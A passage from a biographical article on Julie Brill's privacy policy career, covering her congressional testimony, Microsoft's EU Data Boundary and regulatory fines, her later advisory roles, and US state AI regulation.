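Companies would have to collect only the data reasonably necessary for their purpose, secure it, and avoid unlawful discrimination. They would also have to assess whether their use of data matched what consumers would reasonably expect, and show the assessment to the regulator on request. These duties would increase with the risk. Brill reasoned that people lack the time to manage their privacy at every website they visit. In a May 2019 post, she had called the burden of endless opt-ins and opt-outs "unworkable". She also returned to the subject of data brokers.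 She wanted Congress to require them to register with the federal regulator, following the example of Vermont and California, and to explain how people could exercise their rights.

This went further than most of what she had proposed at the FTC. Reclaim Your Name depended on people visiting a website and correcting their own records. She now had evidence from a website that millions of people had used, and she told senators in written answers that companies "should bear the primary burden".

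Brill wanted the FTC to be able to write privacy rules and fine companies for a first violation, and she wanted state attorneys general to enforce the federal law as well. According to her answers in the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Legislative Proposals to Protect Consumer Data Privacy* (2023), the FTC had 40 employees working on privacy, or one for every 8.25 million Americans. Ireland had one for every 28,000 residents and Italy one for every 498,000. She asked for about 500 more employees for the FTC.

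She was much more cautious about letting individuals sue. When Senator Richard Blumenthal questioned her, she supported letting people seek injunctions (court orders to stop a violation) and proposed that companies have an internal appeals process for refused requests. But she "stopped short" of backing suits for damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Supports Narrow Consumer Right to Sue in Privacy Bill* (2019). At the same hearing, Laura Moy of Georgetown University warned against relying on the FTC, which had brought only 31 cases in more than 20 years under the children's privacy law. Michelle Richardson of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted private suits limited to the most important harms.

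Brill's figures support Moy's argument. With 540 people, the FTC would have had one privacy employee for every 611,000 Americans, which is still fewer per person than Italy. State attorneys general would have helped, but Moy pointed out that even California's large office could manage only three or four privacy prosecutions a year. Injunctions also do little for people whose data has already leaked.

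Brill took a careful position on preemption. In 2003 she had asked Congress to let federal limits on state credit reporting laws lapse. In 2019 she told senators that she applauded the states, but that 50 conflicting laws could become "problematic down the road". She said Microsoft could comply with them all, but many of its customers would struggle. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting FTC chair testifying for an industry coalition, wanted one national law to replace the state ones. Brill did not ask for that and left the question to Congress. She wrote that, "should the Federal law be preemptive", attorneys general should keep enforcing whatever state laws survived.

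She returned to the committee in September 2020 with two new arguments for a privacy law, set out in *Written Testimony of Julie Brill* (2020). The first was that uncertainty about what organisations outside existing health privacy law could do with health data had slowed useful technology during the pandemic. The American law covers hospitals and insurers but not most apps. Microsoft had published its own principles for apps that warned people of exposure to COVID-19, including consent, collection only for public health, and deletion after the emergency, but she thought these were no substitute for a law. Her second argument was that Black Americans and other groups hit hardest by the virus had reason to fear that others would use their data against them, so a privacy law needed civil rights protections.

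### Microsoft's lobbying in Washington state

The first test of these ideas was in Microsoft's home state, where Brill testified in Olympia in 2019 for the Washington Privacy Act, which combined GDPR-style rights with mandatory risk assessments. The Senate passed the bill 46–1, but it stalled in the House amid many amendments, according to *Washington State Privacy Bill Likely Won't Pass This Year* (Grande, 2019). In Microsoft's *Our support for meaningful privacy protection through the Washington Privacy Act* (2019), Brill called states "the laboratories of democracy", the phrase she had used to Congress in 2003. She argued for passing a basic law now and strengthening it later.

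Facial recognition was one of the main difficulties. Microsoft sold the technology and wanted rules allowing its use under certain conditions. Brill described four conditions in a post on the 2020 version, *The new Washington Privacy Act raises the bar for privacy* (2020). Suppliers would open their systems to outside tests for accuracy and bias. Companies would need meaningful consent before adding someone's image to a database, and would post notices wherever they used the technology in public places. A human would have to take part in critical decisions such as mortgage approvals and hiring. Brill had cited the Future of Privacy Forum's praise for the 2019 bill's risk assessments, but she did not mention that the group's comments, *FPF Comments on the Washington Privacy Act, SB 5376* (2019), also suggested leaving facial recognition to a separate law.

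The American Civil Liberties Union of Washington opposed the privacy bill in both years. It objected that the industry had too much influence over the text, that the exemptions were too broad, and that residents would have no right to sue. Brill confirmed that legislators had invited Microsoft to comment on early drafts in 2020, along with dozens of other companies, experts and advocacy groups. The bill died that March because the two chambers could not agree on private lawsuits. The legislature did pass a separate law on government use of facial recognition. The ACLU had wanted a moratorium instead, and critics noted that the law's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft.

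The bill failed in Washington, but Virginia borrowed heavily from it for its own 2021 law, which also didn't allow private lawsuits. Most states that have legislated since have followed Virginia. In 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center and PIRG graded 14 state laws and gave nearly half of them failing grades. Those grades are the best evidence for the critics' view, because Brill argued in 2019 that legislatures would build on a modest first law. Some have, but the template has also given companies a settled standard to defend. Washington passed a health data law in 2023 that allows private suits.

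### Schrems II and the EU Data Boundary

On 16 July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in a case that began with a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The court found that American surveillance law let the authorities take more of Europeans' data than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no adequate remedy in court. It upheld another method of transfer, standard contractual clauses, which the European Commission approves and the sender and recipient sign. But the sender now had to check whether the law in the recipient's country would let the recipient comply with the clauses and, if not, add safeguards or stop the transfer.

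The same day, Brill assured customers that they could lawfully keep using Microsoft's services, since its business contracts already included the clauses. In November 2020, in a post that Microsoft lists as *New steps to defend your data*, she announced two additions. The company would challenge every government demand for a business or public body's data where it had a lawful basis to do so. It would also compensate those customers' users if it disclosed their data in violation of the GDPR and harmed them. Data protection authorities in three German states welcomed the changes but said they did not solve the general problem of transferring data to the United States. A contract cannot release Microsoft from a valid American order, and people who never learn of a disclosure cannot claim compensation for it.

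Brill also told the Senate that the ruling was a reason to pass a federal privacy law. It was a fairly weak reason, because the court had objected to government surveillance, which the consumer privacy bills before the committee would not have changed. The next transatlantic agreement, which took effect in July 2023, relied on a 2022 executive order on surveillance rather than a consumer privacy law.

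Microsoft's more ambitious answer was to move less data. Under the EU Data Boundary, it stores and processes data from European business and public customers within the EU and the four neighbouring countries of the European Free Trade Association. The boundary covers Microsoft 365, Dynamics 365, Power Platform and most Azure cloud services. Microsoft introduced it in stages, which Brill announced alone or with colleagues:

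- From January 2023 it covered customer data, such as documents and emails.
- In January 2024 Microsoft added the remaining personal data, including the pseudonymous identifiers in the logs its systems generate automatically.
- In February 2025 it added data from technical support cases, such as the logs customers send and the notes staff write.

Some data still leaves the boundary. Engineers elsewhere can remotely view data in Europe when they need to fix a service, although Microsoft says they do not store it outside Europe. The company sends some security data abroad to detect attacks that cross regions. Customers also transfer data themselves when they email someone overseas, travel, or choose a service outside the boundary.

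A second limit is the CLOUD Act of 2018, under which American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He added that this had never happened. The boundary therefore reduces routine transfers a good deal but does much less to prevent the kind of surveillance that decided the Schrems case.

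### AI and customers' data

Before 2023 Brill mostly spoke about AI as another reason to pass a privacy law. She told the Senate in 2019 that AI held great promise and would raise further questions about personal information. When Senator John Thune asked whether consumers should have more information and choice about how algorithms select what they see online, she called the issue very important and offered to discuss it. She had gone further at the FTC, where she wanted companies to test their algorithms for discriminatory effects.

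She became more specific after Microsoft put generative AI into its main products. In a December 2023 post, partly reproduced in Brill's article for PYMNTS, she said the company built privacy into products such as its Copilot assistant from the design stage, told users about the systems' limits and sources, and gave them controls over their data. She treated AI as already covered by existing privacy law, and IAPP (2023) noted her promise that Microsoft complied with data protection law wherever it operated.

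In March 2024, Brill made her most concrete commitment to business and public-sector customers. Microsoft would not use their data without permission to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like Copilot. It also would not make the data available to OpenAI, whose models it used. This assurance was valuable to companies worried that a chatbot might repeat their confidential documents to a competitor.

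Consumers got less protection. In August 2024 Microsoft announced that it would start training Copilot's models on data from consumers who used Copilot, Bing and its MSN news service, unless they opted out, though it initially excluded the European Economic Area. A month later LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, drew criticism for training on members' data by default in many countries before it had updated its terms. Neither policy appeared under Brill's name, but both relied on people finding and changing a setting, an approach she had criticised since 2019. Both also protected Europeans more than Americans, whose rights Microsoft had promised in 2018 to raise to the European level.

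Complying with existing law also left hard questions open. A company can delete a person's search history from a database, but it cannot easily find and remove the effects of that history on a model trained on it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said a "legitimate interest" could justify training on personal data if the training was necessary for that interest and people's rights did not outweigh it. The board added that a model trained on personal data was not automatically anonymous, and it left regulators to judge case by case.

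### Findings by regulators

Several regulators faulted Microsoft's practices during these years, including in areas where Brill had set high standards. She told the Senate in December 2019 that Microsoft "does not currently market to kids under 16", and supported a national ban on advertising targeted at children. In June 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC charges that it had broken the children's privacy law on its Xbox service. It had asked children under 13 for details such as a phone number before involving a parent. Until 2019 the sign-up process had included a pre-ticked box that let Microsoft send promotions and share data with advertisers. Between 2015 and 2020 Microsoft had also kept data from children whose parents never completed the process, sometimes for years.

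Microsoft said it had not met customers' expectations. It blamed a technical fault for the retained data, and said it had deleted the data and never used or shared it. The problem began before Brill arrived and continued well into her time there. In April 2018, according to Microsoft's list of her posts, she announced new checks on parental consent for children's accounts, but these were for the EU. The settlement required Microsoft to get parents' consent for older accounts whose holders were still children, and to delete a child's data within two weeks if a parent did not agree.

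The French case also concerned consent. At the 2019 hearing, Senator Deb Fischer asked Brill about websites that steer people into agreeing, and Brill answered that consumers needed an easy way to make "real choices". In December 2022 France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, fined Microsoft's Irish subsidiary €60 million over cookies on its search engine Bing. Bing had placed cookies, including one used for advertising, on visitors' devices without their consent. Until Microsoft added a refusal button in March 2022, visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed two to refuse them. The CNIL acted under French cookie rules, so it did not have to leave the case to Ireland, where Microsoft has its main European base. Microsoft said it had started changing its practices before the investigation, and disputed the CNIL's view that it needed consent for cookies that detect advertising fraud.

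In October 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission imposed the largest fine, €310 million, on LinkedIn for analysing members' behaviour and targeting advertisements at them without a valid legal basis. LinkedIn said it believed it had complied with the GDPR but would change its advertising practices. LinkedIn ran its own privacy programme, so the decision is poor evidence about Brill's work.

Regulators also examined Microsoft 365, the product at the centre of the Data Boundary. Germany's data protection authorities concluded in November 2022 that organisations could not show they were using it lawfully, partly because Microsoft did not explain clearly enough which data it processed for its own purposes. Microsoft disagreed. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, reached a similar conclusion about the European Commission's use of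 the software, finding that the Commission had not specified clearly enough which data Microsoft could collect and why, or ensured adequate protection for data that left Europe. The supervisor ordered the Commission to stop unprotected transfers by 9 December 2024.

That decision was against the Commission as the customer, and carried no fine. Microsoft said the concerns arose largely from stricter transparency rules that apply only to EU institutions, and both Microsoft and the Commission challenged the decision in court. In July 2025 the supervisor closed the case after the Commission tightened its contract with Microsoft, limited the purposes for which the company could use data and allowed transfers only to named countries.

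## Leaving Microsoft, advisory work and views on AI regulation, 2025 and 2026

In early June 2025 Brill announced on LinkedIn that she would retire from Microsoft at the end of July. She had been leading about 250 people there, according to her Future of Privacy Forum biography. Cari Benn, who had worked at Microsoft for 18 years, succeeded her as chief privacy officer after serving as assistant chief privacy officer and then associate general counsel for privacy and accessibility, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Taps Chief Privacy Officer From In-House Legal Team* (2025). *FPF's 2026 DC Privacy Forum* (Garvin, 2026) lists Benn in the post a year later.

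Brill planned to open a consultancy, Brill Strategies, in September, with Microsoft as its first customer. According to GeekWire, it would cover "geopolitical, sovereignty, and regulatory challenges" and the adoption of AI. She took on several other posts over the following months.

| Start | Post | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Founder, Brill Strategies | Advises global companies on regulation and governance |
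| 2025 | Expert in residence, Harvard Law School and Harvard Innovation Labs | Mentors students who are launching AI products; works on technology policy with the Berkman Klein Center |
| Unclear | Senior fellow, Future of Privacy Forum | Fellowship at a privacy think tank |
| November 2025 | Board member, Ethyca | Advises on privacy governance, regulation and responsible AI |
| About March 2026 | National advisor, Manatt | Advises clients' boards and executives on privacy, data security and AI |

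### What Ethyca and Manatt sell

Ethyca sells software for controlling personal data inside a company. It records where data came from, what the person consented to and which rules apply, and enforces those limits as the data moves between systems. If a customer gave an address only for deliveries, for instance, the software should stop another team from training a model on it.

Kieran (2025), the firm's founder, argued in *Ethyca Welcomes Julie Brill and Daniel Weitzner to Our Board* that companies without these records must either accept too much risk or check everything by hand. Citing the research institute RAND, Kieran said this was why 80 percent of AI projects fail. This overstates RAND's 2024 report, which gave the figure as other people's estimate and listed poor data as only one of several causes.

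Brill makes a similar argument in a remark that Ethyca uses in its advertising. She said that almost every enterprise claims to have data governance but lacks it, at least in a form that works for AI. She may well be right, since few companies built their records with model training in mind. But she gave no figures, and Ethyca sells a solution to the problem she described.

Manatt is a law firm with a consulting business. It advises companies on developing and launching AI products, handles privacy litigation, and represents clients before the FTC and state attorneys general, the kinds of office where Brill spent her public career. It also sells a service meant to get AI products to market faster while addressing standards for safety, fairness and compliance. In Manatt's announcement, Brill said that governance requirements "continue to change" and that every company was now a data company.

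Both firms gain when companies worry about AI rules. But Brill gave her two most informative interviews on the subject in May and June 2025, before she joined either firm, so the relevant interest in those interviews is Microsoft's.

### Laws that companies of every size can carry out

Brill gave the first interview on stage at a Fortune conference in Riyadh. She said she had always felt behind the technology at the FTC, and that AI had made this worse: "What used to take years to get out now takes months." *The pace of innovation in tech has accelerated from years to months* (Nolan, 2025) reports that she thought regulators were doing "not a bad job" of keeping up, but that some governments had rushed to regulate AI because they felt they had "missed the boat on social media". She wanted lawmakers to step back and make sure that "companies across the spectrum", including startups, could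 carry out their laws.

There is a good argument for this. A company of Microsoft's size can hire lawyers to deal with almost any law, so complicated rules may protect it from smaller rivals. But lawmakers can help small companies either by simplifying the rules for everyone, which would also make compliance easier for Microsoft, or by putting lighter duties on small companies and low-risk uses. Brill did not say which she preferred or name a rule she would change. Her 2019 proposal to the Senate, under which a company's duties would increase with the risk, suggests she would prefer the second.

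The European Commission soon proposed some of what she had asked for. The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, and giving mid-sized companies some of the concessions already meant for small ones. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards showing companies how to comply were not ready. Brill had anticipated this problem fairly well, since a company can hardly follow a law before it knows what compliance involves. But a delay helps the largest companies as much as startups, and it also postpones protection for the people these systems assess.

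Eleven days earlier, Brill had heard a very different view while moderating a debate at MozFest, a technology festival in Barcelona. She asked whether rules designed for industrial-era technologies still worked for AI, and mostly left the answers to her guests. According to the transcript at archive.tw (2025), the economist Francesca Bria said that Europe was "not really" enforcing its technology laws, partly because of American threats, and that it needed to tax large technology companies and build alternatives to them.

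Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, gave an example of fast lawmaking. Fraudsters were using AI-generated copies of famous people to advertise fake investments. Taiwan sent 200,000 random text messages asking for ideas, then brought together 447 people, chosen to represent the population, in online groups of ten. Only ideas that a group agreed on could go further. One was to make platforms liable for a victim's whole loss if they had shown the victim an unsigned investment advertisement. The assembly met in March, and by July Taiwan had changed two laws. Tang said the fake advertisements had since disappeared from Facebook and YouTube there. The problem was narrow and nearly everyone disliked the fraudsters, but the example suggests that governments can sometimes legislate at the speed Brill described.

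### How regulators learn about the technology

In Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Departing Privacy Chief Calls for Regulator Outreach* (26 June 2025), Brill estimated that the FTC had been "a year or two" behind companies during her time there. She thought the FTC and its counterparts abroad had since narrowed the gap to between six months and a year.

These are impressions, and they are less encouraging than they sound. Brill said in Riyadh that products that once took years now take months. If so, a regulator six months behind today may have missed more than a regulator two years behind had in 2012. Brill seemed to recognise this, since she added that a lot now happens in those six months.

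She wanted chief privacy officers to explain their companies' technology to regulators. She said it was "very hard to make rules or write guidance or investigate cases" without understanding the technology, and that companies would always know their products best, even though regulators had hired their own technologists. She also expected privacy officers to lead their companies' work on AI or have a major part in it, because AI depends on data governance.

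Ashkan Soltani, a former FTC chief technologist who later ran California's privacy agency, agreed that regulators need to understand technology but disagreed about who should teach them. He told Bloomberg Law that relying on industry "risks skewing our understanding" and encourages technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path that everyone else must adapt to. Many regulators now employ experts from universities and industry, who can look beyond "a few powerful firms with the means to lobby".

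Ian Barlow, a former deputy director of the FTC's policy planning office who now practises at the law firm Wiley Rein, took a view closer to Brill's. He said outreach could help companies if they were open and detailed, and if they explained a technology before the FTC's leaders had decided what to do. This is sensible advice for a company, but it also illustrates Soltani's worry. The companies that can afford to brief officials early will shape how those officials see the problem, and people whom the technology harms will rarely have spoken to them by then.

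Brill is right that outsiders cannot easily learn how a company's systems work, but her career suggests that voluntary briefings are not enough. The FTC learned how data brokers operated by ordering them to hand over information. Microsoft talked to European regulators for years, and the German authorities still found its account of Microsoft 365 unclear. A regulator probably needs briefings to know what to ask, and its own experts and legal powers to check the answers.

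### The forecast about the states

Brill also told Bloomberg Law that while Washington discussed preemption, "we will see the states move forward" on AI, as they had on data breaches and general privacy law. Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Five days after the interview appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

The forecast was fairly safe, since Colorado had passed a broad AI law in 2024, the governor of Texas had signed one a few days before the interview appeared, and New York's legislature had just approved another. It has held up well despite a federal campaign to stop states from regulating AI.

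The Texas law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Dallas Innovates. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced AI models. Their developers must publish safety frameworks and tell the state about incidents of critical harm within 72 hours of discovering them, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). New York and California also have laws on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. From 2027, California will require operators to report each year on how they refer users in crisis for help.

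Colorado's rules are the closest to Brill's earlier concerns. From 1 January 2027, according to Alston & Bird (2026), businesses there must tell people that they use automated systems to make decisions. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must notify the person affected and, where "commercially reasonable", let that person appeal to a human reviewer. This second notice resembles the one a lender must give under the FCRA, but it is required even if the company did not buy a credit report. Brill described that gap in the FCRA in 2015. Colorado has also delayed regulation, since its 2024 law was originally due to take effect in February 2026.

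In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order meant to halt state-by-state AI regulation and prepare for federal preemption. On 20 March 2026 the administration followed it with a national framework, which Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described as a sweeping set of nonbinding recommendations for legislation. Dion Bregman, a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Trump AI Framework* (2026), saw this as a shift from directing agencies to asking Congress for a law. In May, K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) compared the situation to privacy law, much as Brill had, with states acting while Washington debated. By the autumn, Congress had still not overridden the states' AI laws.

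*Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), by the law firm Benesch, found that state attorneys general were also ahead of federal regulators on enforcement, using existing consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws and often working together across several states. Brill had worked the same way on data breaches for Vermont. Benesch advises companies facing such cases, so it has some reason to stress the risk of enforcement.

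Her comparison with breach and privacy law fits less well in one respect, because the federal government has powers over AI companies that do not depend on a new law from Congress, and it used them in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*, reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accused Washington of regulating AI without transparent rules after it abruptly applied export controls to Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC has also taken a broad view of its existing authority. By October it was holding companies responsible under consumer protection law for what their AI agents do, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. The states have led on legislation, as Brill expected, but companies developing the most advanced models also have to follow what the executive branch does.

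### Digital sovereignty and later talks

Brill's newest project concerns digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its essential computing and AI services and protect its data without depending on the goodwill of foreign governments or companies. According to the Berkman Klein Center, she is leading a programme at the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy conferences, to help create an international forum on the subject. This appears to be the programme the foundation launched in March 2026 with a conference for "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China. The foundation's *Digital sovereignty for middle powers in an age of AI* (2026) argues that such countries cannot realistically build everything themselves, because cloud services and advanced AI cost too much and depend on global supply chains.

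This continues her work on Microsoft's EU Data Boundary. The premise is hard to dispute for most countries, and it also suits American cloud companies, since countries that cannot replace them will have to negotiate terms with them. Bria, who leads the EuroStack project to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, also rejects isolation. But she wants Europe to build far more of its own infrastructure, starting with a €10 billion fund, and to reserve half of public technology purchases for open and sovereign systems by 2030.

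Brill's other recent appearances add little to her published views. In October 2025 she joined former privacy chiefs of Google and Apple on a panel listed in IAPP's *Big Tech Behind the Scenes* (2025), and the next day she discussed her career with IAPP's president. Her February 2026 talk at Harvard was to cover how privacy law can help govern AI, including surveillance and micro-targeting, according to Harvard Law School's *Data Privacy and the Future of AI Governance* (2026). No transcript appears to be public. She moderated a session on AI safety at a 2024 conference but has made no known public statement on catastrophic AI risk or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.
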